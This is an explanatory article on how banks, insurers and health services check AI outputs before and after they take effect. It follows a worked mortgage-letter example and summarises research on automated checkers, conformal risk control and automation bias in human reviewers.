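# Checks before and after AI outputs take effect in regulated industries

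## What are the layers, and when does each one act?

Banks, brokers, insurers and health services use artificial intelligence (AI) to write to customers, score loan applications, flag suspicious payments and draft medical reports. An output is anything an AI system produces that can affect someone. A wrong output can lose someone money or deprive them of treatment, so firms use several controls. Some act on an output before it takes effect, some examine it afterwards, and some apply to the system as a whole. Each control is a layer that can catch errors the others missed.

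An industry counts as regulated here if its firms or professionals need a licence to work, the law requires them to keep records that outsiders can later inspect, and a public supervisor can examine and punish them. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its handbook *Internal Control* requires examiners to assess each bank's controls in every supervisory cycle. The power to punish rests more on law than on guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, covers validation and monitoring of the models that banks rely on. According to KPMG, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, but they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance also excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, as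 "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker.

Singapore's central bank issued broader guidelines. They apply to all financial institutions and AI technologies and cover a system's whole life cycle, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the oversight requirements apply from October 2027 and the life-cycle controls from October 2028.

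### Two meanings of "before" and "after"

The words "before" and "after" can refer to the life of an AI system or to the life of a single output. A bank that claims to check its AI "before use" may have tested the software last year and now send every letter unread, or it may have tested very little and have an employee read each letter before it goes out. Each version of the system goes live only once, while every letter is a new output that can be checked before or after it is sent.

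| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole system** | Validation: testing for the intended use, normally before the system goes live | Monitoring: continuing measurement of how the live system performs |
| **One output** | Pre-action check: a control on that output before it takes effect | Post-action review: an examination of outputs that have taken effect, in full or by sample |

These four control points overlap because monitoring starts at launch and runs alongside every check and review.

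### One letter at the four points

Suppose a bank's AI system drafts replies to borrowers who want to pause their mortgage payments. One borrower, who has lost her job, asks for a three-month pause. She owes £150,000 at 5% interest with 20 years to run, and pays £990 a month. The system drafts a reply granting the pause and stating, incorrectly, that her payments will return to £990 afterwards. They will actually rise to about £1,010 a month, because interest builds up during the pause and the loan's end date doesn't change.

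The bank validated the system some months before the borrower wrote. A team that had not built it ran several hundred old requests through it and compared the drafts with the correct answers. Nearly all requests then came from borrowers on a relief scheme that charged no interest during a payment pause and added the missed months to the end of the loan. Those borrowers did go back to their old payment, so the drafts were correct. The team could see how the system performed over many cases, but not this borrower's letter, which did not exist yet. It could change almost anything, from the system's instructions to the types of request it handles, and it could refuse the launch.

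In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against testing a system less because staff will read every draft. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes unsafe or incorrect ones. The system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

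The pre-action check takes place after the letter is drafted but before the bank sends it. Software first compares the payment in the letter with the payment in the loan record. The record still shows £990, so the figures match and the draft goes to an employee. He can consult the loan file and the borrower's message, then correct the figure, reject the draft or telephone the borrower. This is the bank's last chance to stop the mistake from reaching her, so the EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential. However, the employee can change only this letter, not the system, and a dozen colleagues may be reviewing drafts with the same fault.

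Some months later, a reviewer in the bank's quality team picks the letter out of a sample. The reviewer can see that the borrower resumed paying £990, that the bank's records show a shortfall of £20 a month, and that she has complained. Nobody could have seen any of this on the day of approval. The bank cannot unsend the letter, but it can write again, cancel the shortfall, repair her credit record and search for other letters with the same sentence. If she took on a car lease because she trusted the £990 figure, a second letter will not release her from the lease.

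Throughout this time, an analyst has been monitoring the number of drafts that employees amend, the complaints per thousand letters and the mix of incoming requests. The analyst notices that borrowers on the relief scheme, who once made nine in ten requests, now make four in ten. This is drift, a change in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Here, the bank validated its system mostly on requests from borrowers on the scheme. A £20 error in one letter would never show in the analyst's figures, but the analyst may notice the drift before anyone has found a wrong letter, and can ask the bank to stop the system from answering ordinary borrowers until the validation team has tested a corrected version.

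### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors use older terms that classify controls by what they do about errors. *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026), from the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, defines three types. Preventive controls make errors or fraud less likely, for example by requiring approval for a transaction or ensuring that no one person controls all its phases. Detective controls identify problems after they happen, through reconciliations or automatic flags for unusual activity. Corrective controls fix the problem and its cause, through measures such as a new policy or more training. Internal audit is not one of these types because auditors assess whether the controls exist and work, but do not operate them.

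A check that happens before an output takes effect can still be classed as "detective" rather than "preventive". The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller gives the example of an agency whose accounting staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the delivery records before it pays for goods. The Office classes that comparison as detective. *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, from the compliance blog Radical Compliance, raises the same difficulty with the EDPS paper. It observes that a person who notices a faulty AI decision and stops it in time is doing both jobs, and half-jokingly proposes the name "detecto-preventive".

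Whether a check detects or prevents a problem depends on which event counts as the problem. An employee who spots the £990 has detected a wrong draft and prevented a wrong letter. Official advice has the same ambiguity. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal managers, puts new emphasis on preventive controls, which for an AI system could mean either more thorough validation or a stricter pre-action check.

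### How a check stops an output

Software that finds a problem can stop the output with a hard block, which the user cannot override, or alert the user with a soft warning, which the user can dismiss. The invented bank might set a hard block for any letter whose payment differs from a fresh calculation, and a soft warning for any letter to a borrower outside the relief scheme.

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check catches. If 40 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the check stops 30 of those, its sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%. Sensitivity doesn't account for correct drafts that the check holds up, so a check that stopped all 1,000 drafts would have a sensitivity of 100% even though the bank would send no letters. The bank can't calculate sensitivity from the check's own log, because the log lists only the drafts that were stopped. Someone also has to find the ten errors the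 check missed, for example by rereading letters that passed.

A third possibility is escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person because a rule or low confidence requires it. The EDPS describes a welfare system that should alert an official, and where necessary hand over the case, when an applicant's income records conflict with their declared income. It warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless its designers gave it an explicit way to hand over the case. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) wants oversight to be proportionate to risk and properly documented. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist's questions include whether an organisation has escalation procedures and logs, and whether operators have authority to override or suspend the system.

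### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when they must approve an output before it takes effect, and on the loop when they watch a system act by itself and can step in. Other sources use these terms more loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) counts people as in the loop when they are an active part of the system's operating cycle, even if they have no power to approve outputs, and describes those on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. The proposed version of Singapore's guidelines also used the term human "over the loop", according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*.

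Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, trace the terms to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and illustrate them with two examples from clinical trials. In the first, an AI system selects possible participants, and a researcher in the loop reviews the selection against each patient's health and medical history. In the second, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects, and people step in when it flags a report it cannot handle, such as one where the seriousness is in doubt. Kandikatla and Radeljić class this as on the loop, but the label fits only the unflagged reports. A person has to settle each flagged report, and so is in the loop for that case. The two terms therefore describe how a firm treats a given output, and one system can have both arrangements.

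A supervisor on the loop may also act either before or after an output takes effect. If the invented bank held its letters for an hour before posting them, a supervisor watching the queue could still pull one out, but if it emailed them at once, the supervisor could only stop the next one.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three kinds of human oversight, based on the overseer's job. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others.

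Real-time oversight means continuous monitoring in which a person can halt, modify or override a single output before it causes harm or breaks the rules. Their example is a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-generated report. On the timeline this is mainly the pre-action check, but the match is not exact because harm can come after an output takes effect. The bank's letter takes effect when it goes out, but it does the borrower little harm until she plans around it, so a correction the next morning would still arrive "before harm".

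In systemic oversight, the overseer may retrain or redesign the AI system, or change the task, staffing or organisation around it, to prevent future harm. For example, a designer might watch for drift over many tasks and eventually retrain the model. This layer corresponds to monitoring and draws on the findings of post-action review. It often relies on data from days or weeks, and some faults appear only in such data. Gaube and colleagues mention problems of fairness between groups. A bank might refuse payment pauses to one group of borrowers more often than to another, even though each refusal looked reasonable to the employee who approved it.

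Compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties, is harder to assign to a layer. The definition describes an overseer who monitors "in real-time", but the example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. The officer is responding to outputs that have already taken effect, and the retraining is meant to benefit later patients. Going by the example, compliance oversight belongs with post-action review and monitoring. The definition also allows for a pre-action check, in which an officer could stop an unlawful letter before it is sent.

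Validation is not one of the three, which all apply while a system is in use. Gaube and colleagues do say that developers may need to build in guardrails before deployment for systems of many interacting AI models, where real-time oversight may not be feasible.

The three kinds are roles, and one person may hold several. In the paper's hospital example, an AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who uses the tool also overrides its mistakes and reports them to a clinical safety officer, who looks for patterns. A governance committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and notify the vendor.

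Gaube and colleagues argue that these people can help only if the relevant information is available to them and they notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and the intervention has to be feasible at that moment. The bank employee had the authority, and correcting a figure takes seconds. But the correct payment, £1,010, appeared in neither the draft nor the loan record, so he would have had to suspect the £990 and work out the new payment himself. Correcting the letter would have helped only that borrower. To help the other borrowers outside the scheme, he would also have had to report the fault to the people who maintain the system.

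## What can automated checks stop before an output takes effect?

An automated check compares an output with a reference, such as a list of permitted actions, a rule, a record or a second AI model's judgement. It catches only the errors that this comparison exposes. The mortgage bank's software passed the £990 letter because the loan record showed the same figure. Other kinds of check could have stopped the letter, but only with more information than the payment on record.

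### Five kinds of check

A bank can restrict the actions available to its system. It could let the system draft letters but give it no means of sending them or waiving a fee. To enforce this, the software must identify each action and check whether the system has permission for it. It doesn't check whether a permitted letter is correct, so the £990 would pass. Brokers place similar limits on trading orders.

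*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a written policy into limits on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. In a test with airline bookings, the limits cut the rate of policy violations from 36.8% to 2.6%, counting only the clauses that the researchers had encoded. When a second model compared the agents' actions with the full policy, it flagged 14 more changes that the limits had allowed, including one where the agent had not recalculated a price.

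A fixed rule checks whether an output's content meets a condition. *interwhen* (2026) gives the example of a refund policy, where software checks that the money goes back to the account or card used for the payment. The software needs the payment source and the refund destination in a form it can compare. A rule that recalculates each mortgage payment would have stopped the £990 letter, but it needs the balance, the interest rate, the remaining term and the length of the pause.

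Vague instructions such as "respond as soon as possible" are much harder to turn into rules than precise ones. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports large gains from formal rules when the policy was objective, but limited gains when it was subjective, because the language model made mistakes translating the text into formal terms. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a fixed rule can be wrong even though it gives the same answer every time, and that a set of such rules can be incomplete.

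Software can also work out what many rules imply together. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services product that uses language models to translate a policy into logic, then checks a chatbot's answers against it. In their example, a park charges $50, with discounts for seniors and for the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. The software finds that the visit can cost $35.34 if the visitor pays part of the fee with cheap credit. Two versions of Anthropic's model Claude accepted the chatbot's answer.

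Comparing an output with source records catches names, figures and references that don't match. Amazon Pharmacy's system for drafting medicine directions, described in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, stops if the details it has extracted don't match the medicine catalogue, for example if it has "apply" for a tablet and the catalogue lists "take". In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model asked to extract references from 50 court judgments returned 264, of which 31 were invented. A filter that compared each reference with the judgment removed 29 of the invented references and 7 of the 233 real ones.

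The filter did well because the judgment contained everything it needed, but other records may be incomplete. *CuraView* (2026), which compares medical text with patient records, caught a changed diagnosis and a changed drug but wrongly flagged a treatment that the record only implied.

A second model can judge what an output means as well as check whether values match. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one model answer questions about heart disease. Another model split each answer into single claims, looked up five guideline passages for each one and labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. Such a checker must have the relevant evidence and interpret it correctly, and it may make the same mistakes as the first model. Its main advantage is speed. *Artificial Authority*, a review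 of these methods in healthcare, cites a model that graded a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes.

Finally, a system can give each output a confidence score and escalate those below a threshold. One way to score an output is to repeat the work and count how often the results agree. An and colleagues use three language models to translate each answer into logic, and by default the product treats the answer as ambiguous unless all three translations agree. Escalation only helps if wrong outputs tend to get low scores. The mortgage system had correctly told hundreds of borrowers that their payment would not change, so it might well have given the £990 a high score.

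### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 letters, of which 1% are wrong. A check flags 90% of the wrong letters (its sensitivity) and 5% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Wrong letters | Correct letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged letters, about 15%, contain errors. If an employee needs five minutes to check each flagged letter, the review takes 49 hours, including 41 spent on correct letters. This is still far less than the 833 hours needed to read every letter. But an employee who finds nothing wrong in six letters out of seven may stop looking carefully.

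The share of flags that point to real errors depends heavily on how common errors are. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a model that graded 1,285 past exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant. If the paper counts a correct answer as the "positive" result, as it appears to, the model caught 90.2% of wrong answers and flagged 5.4% of correct ones, almost the same rates as in the example above. But the figures also imply that about 27% of the answers were wrong, so about 86% of the flags were real. That share falls as an AI system improves. If only 0.1% of the 10,000 letters in the example were wrong, the same check would catch 9 errors and raise about 500 false alarms.

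Hospitals have long had this problem with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. Staff, not an AI system, enter the dose, and the pump checks it against fixed limits. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. The pumps gave 3.8 million soft warnings, and staff overrode 96.4% of them. Hard blocks accounted for 68% of what the study calls "good catches", but it counted every hard block as a catch, whether or not the dose would have done harm. Many of the overrides may have been right, since doctors often raise doses on purpose. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and then dismiss true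 ones too.

Making a check stricter usually stops more wrong answers but also holds back more right ones. An and colleagues compared several methods on about 1,700 answers. Their strictest version stopped 98.2% of the wrong answers but also held back 85% of the right ones. A single language model acting as judge stopped 93.7% of the wrong answers and held back 65% of the right ones. A method that judged each response as a whole held back only 12% of the right answers but let through almost half of the wrong ones.

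### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate. It starts from a calibration set of past cases for which experts have established the right answer.

Suppose a hospital's AI system drafts discharge letters and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Doctors examine 99 past drafts and find 20 wrong. The hospital will escalate any draft that scores at or below a threshold, λ. A wrong draft that scores above λ is a miss, and the hospital wants misses to make up at most 5% of all drafts. It chooses the lowest λ that satisfies this inequality:

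n/(n+1) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration drafts (99), R(λ) is the share of them that are misses at threshold λ, and α is the target (0.05). The term 1/(n+1) counts the next draft, which nobody has examined, as a miss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes the result as the smallest threshold at which the error rate over all n+1 cases is certain to meet the target.

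| Threshold λ | Misses among 99 drafts | Left side of the inequality | Correct drafts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 10% | 6 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 7% | 11 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2% | 37 |

At 0.70 the left side is 99/100 × 4/99 + 1/100, which is exactly 5%, so the hospital chooses 0.70. On the calibration set, this escalates 35 drafts, 16 of them wrong, and misses four other wrong drafts. The target applies to all drafts, and these four are about 4% of the total, even though they are 20% of the wrong ones. If only one of the 99 drafts had been wrong, the hospital could have met its 5% target without escalating anything.

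*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the conditions for the guarantee, including that raising the threshold must never increase the loss, here the number of misses. Escalation meets this condition, but software that rewrites whatever it flags may not, because at a higher threshold it may rewrite more correct text. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that without this condition the error rate can rise almost to its maximum, whatever the target. Angelopoulos has since extended the method to cases where the condition fails.

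The other main condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before choosing which one to call new. Suppose that at λ = 0.70, misses make up 3% of letters about adults and 23% of letters about children. When nine in ten letters are about adults, the average is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%. If the hospital then takes over a children's clinic and half of its letters are about children, the average rises to 13%, but this change doesn't show up in the old calibration set. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the hospital was meeting its target before the takeover even though the rate for children was already 23%.

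*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI summaries of five kinds of medical text. A model graded each summary sentence five times, and software flagged sentences with low average scores. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. On summaries not used for calibration, the average was between 5.7% and 12.8%. The software flagged 8–24% of sentences and caught 83–95% of the unsupported ones. The reported error rates imply that between a fifth and a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported. Rejecting whole summaries to meet the same target would have discarded 28–84% of them.

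Most of the calibration labels in that study came from GPT-5, and the grader was the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the two may have made the same errors. When the researchers added label errors that matched the grader's mistakes, the miss rate rose to 16–17% on two text types and 27% on another. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, the software still flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences. Thresholds were less reliable when carried over to a different kind of text, so a hospital would need to recalibrate them for each new use.

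### Tests on medical, financial and legal material

In an unusually thorough test of their checker, Masimov and colleagues ran 160 cardiology questions three times, with four ways of retrieving guideline passages, and examined all 606 flags by hand. Depending on the retrieval method, 45–51% of the flags identified real errors. Some of the other flags were on claims that were correct under a different edition of the guidelines. A single run found only 36–41% of the 59 distinct errors that a doctor confirmed, while three runs together found 71–80%. By a rough calculation from their figures, the checker wrongly flagged only about 2% of correct claims, but errors were so rare that these false alarms made up about half of its flags.

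The system then rewrote the flagged claims. The researchers report real errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure counts only claims the checker still rejected at the end. The rewriting itself introduced 17 of these 49 errors. The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From these, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 wrong claims, compared with the 284 real errors among the flagged claims.

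Results for other medical checkers vary with the task. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* compared six models with expert judges on German clinical texts. If the models had replaced the experts, they would have missed 10.2% of clinical errors and changed 57.2% of the ratings on individual texts. According to the audit, the models are not a safe substitute for experts.

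In finance, automated checks miss some types of error much more often than others. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, planted nine types of error in answers about US company filings. A language model checking the answers missed 5.3% of false statements about regulation and 6.8% of wrong numbers, but 38.2% of reasoning errors. For most types, it missed large changes to the correct answer more often than small ones. A revised checker reached 95.6% accuracy, but its instructions included the correct answer, which a bank checking a live output would not have.

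Automated checks can also miss errors in numbers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of overt errors but 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure, measured on a sample of only 50.

General safety filters do much worse on financial material. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested models that screen text for forbidden content. Their developers had trained them mainly on subjects such as violence and crime, but the test covered breaches such as improper investment advice. The most sensitive version caught 25% of unsafe outputs and also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business queries. These models are older, but a newer filter trained on the wrong risks could have the same weakness.

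A check built on a firm's own rules looks more promising. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank. The prototype checked documents prepared by bank staff, not by an AI system. A language model drew 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and applied them to 11 real loan applications. The prototype found 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions and some that staff had overlooked. Voboril reports that it tends to flag too much, but did not measure its false-alarm rate.

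*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI systems on short legal texts, more than half of which contained an error such as an invented case or an altered quotation. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags marked real errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags marked real ones. A larger share of the flags would be false in ordinary legal work, where errors are rarer.

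### Blind spots

A check cannot test an output against a fact it doesn't have. In Voboril's test, 25 of the 396 rule checks reported missing information, mostly because the facts were in documents the prototype could not open. Reporting the gap is the right response, but checkers often treat missing evidence as proof of an error. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in a free legal database did not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as false, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test on Korean financial documents, likewise found that leading models struggle to recognise when a source does not contain the answer.

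An output can also leave out facts. A summary that omits a patient's allergy may contain no false sentence. To find omissions, a checker has to decide which parts of the source mattered. Bedi and colleagues' system could meet its target for omissions only by having clinicians review 26–72% of the source sentences, depending on the type of text.

Rules also miss errors that nobody foresaw. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, one respondent described a system that gave no alert about a patient's blood-thinning drugs. Two lumbar punctures went ahead, although a needle in the spine can cause dangerous bleeding in such patients. When a rule is missing, no alert is logged, so the log looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

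Some errors appear only across many outputs. If the mortgage bank refuses payment pauses to one group more often than to another, each refusal letter might still satisfy every rule and match every record. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* gives a larger example, in which many firms rely on one model that favours certain securities, and their combined trades unsettle the market. Software can count refusals by group, but it needs many letters to tell a real difference from chance, and by then the bank has sent them.

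## How reliably do people catch errors when they approve AI outputs?

When software cannot distinguish wrong letters from right ones, a bank can require an employee to approve each letter before it goes out. The errors he catches depend on the conditions in which he works. To find the error in the letter that quoted a borrower her old payment of £990, he needs time to work through the case, and he has to know that interest builds up during a payment pause. He also needs a figure from a source other than the loan record, because the record shows £990 too. If he finds the error, he needs the authority to reject the draft. He also has to be looking for errors, which is hard if the last 300 letters were all correct.

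Firms often assume these conditions are met. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently.

### Experiments with wrong AI outputs

The most direct test is to give people AI outputs that contain deliberate errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each case, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

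Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. It was probably larger on those three cases alone, since both groups received sound advice on the other three. Trust in the AI may not explain every failure on the cases with flawed advice, because no group worked without AI and some physicians might have failed them on their own.

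Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated these two causes by recording each doctor's own answer first. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the doctors saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were the system's own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

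| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

When the AI was wrong, the doctors ended with the right answer only about a third of the time. In 44 of the 61 failures, the doctor was wrong before seeing the AI's answer. In the other 17, the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. More of the missed errors therefore came from lack of knowledge than from deference to the AI.

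The doctors also judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When they had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible even without the citations.

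In two studies, pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, deferred to AI much less often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted 12 cases in which adopting its error caused harm.

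These rates depend heavily on the denominator. Those 12 cases are 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong. The 17 right answers that the dermatology physicians abandoned are 2% of all their decisions, 18% of the AI's errors, and 35% of the errors where the physician had started with the right answer.

In banking, reviewers' own preferences can affect how reliably they catch errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants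 which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even so, the professionals favoured men when advised by the discriminatory AI, whereas without AI they had tended to favour women. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

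Interviews after the experiment suggest that formal authority to refuse may not be enough. Participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only a few euros were at stake in the experiment, so people may take more care with real lending decisions, but they would also face stronger pressure to follow company policy.

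Some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automated tests did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. The £990 letter also contained a silent defect, since it had passed the bank's software before it reached the employee.

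Omissions are also hard to spot. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, points out that a reader has to notice what is missing, whereas a false statement is on the page to correct.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. To measure it, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Chanda et al. and Rosbach et al. recorded these decisions, so they could count the right answers that people gave up. The trial in Pakistan could not separate automation bias from the loss of good advice.

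Anchoring is a pull towards the first figure or opinion that a person sees, and it can affect someone who does think about the case. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate. The weight she gave the advice is therefore 10/20, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. People typically move about 0.3 of the way towards advice. In an earlier study of family doctors judging cancer risk with AI, the average was 0.54.

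Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own estimates did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. It did not make wrong advice overturn correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Giving advice equal weight is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either one, but it does harm when the advice is wrong and the expert can't tell. The experiment tested anchoring on numbers. A fluent draft may affect readers differently, because a reader who starts from a draft may never form an initial view.

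A third cause is fatigue from volume. Research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that large numbers of recommendations tire clinicians, who then accept fewer of them. Fatigue might instead lead people to accept more AI drafts, because approving a draft usually takes less effort than rejecting it. None of the experiments above varied the number of cases, so they cannot show how quickly attention declines over a day of approvals.

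The rarity of errors has a clearer effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. They had no AI advice to defer to, so rarity alone was enough to cause this change.

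Adding reviewers did not help in the 10% condition, where the majority vote of seven students on each image missed even more cancerous cells than a typical student did. The students had all learned to expect healthy cells, so they tended to make the same mistakes. An AI system that writes letters may be wrong 1% of the time or less, well below the rates of cancerous cells in this experiment. Its reviewers might miss an even larger share of errors, but they would also be professionals reading text rather than students looking at cells.

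### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the mortgage example, the employee would calculate the borrower's new payment before opening the draft. This would give him an independent figure of about £1,010 and protect him from anchoring on the draft's £990.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on "cognitive forcing", a group of measures that includes this one. In one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three cognitive forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors answered first, and they still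 gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's opinion first or giving their own first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference could easily be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers had not planted errors, so the trial mostly measured how well the physicians used good advice, and judging first might still help when the advice is bad.

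Physicians in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system, and its answers then tended to match theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A firm that wants two independent opinions has to keep the person's answer out of the AI system, and the AI's answer from the person, until both are complete.

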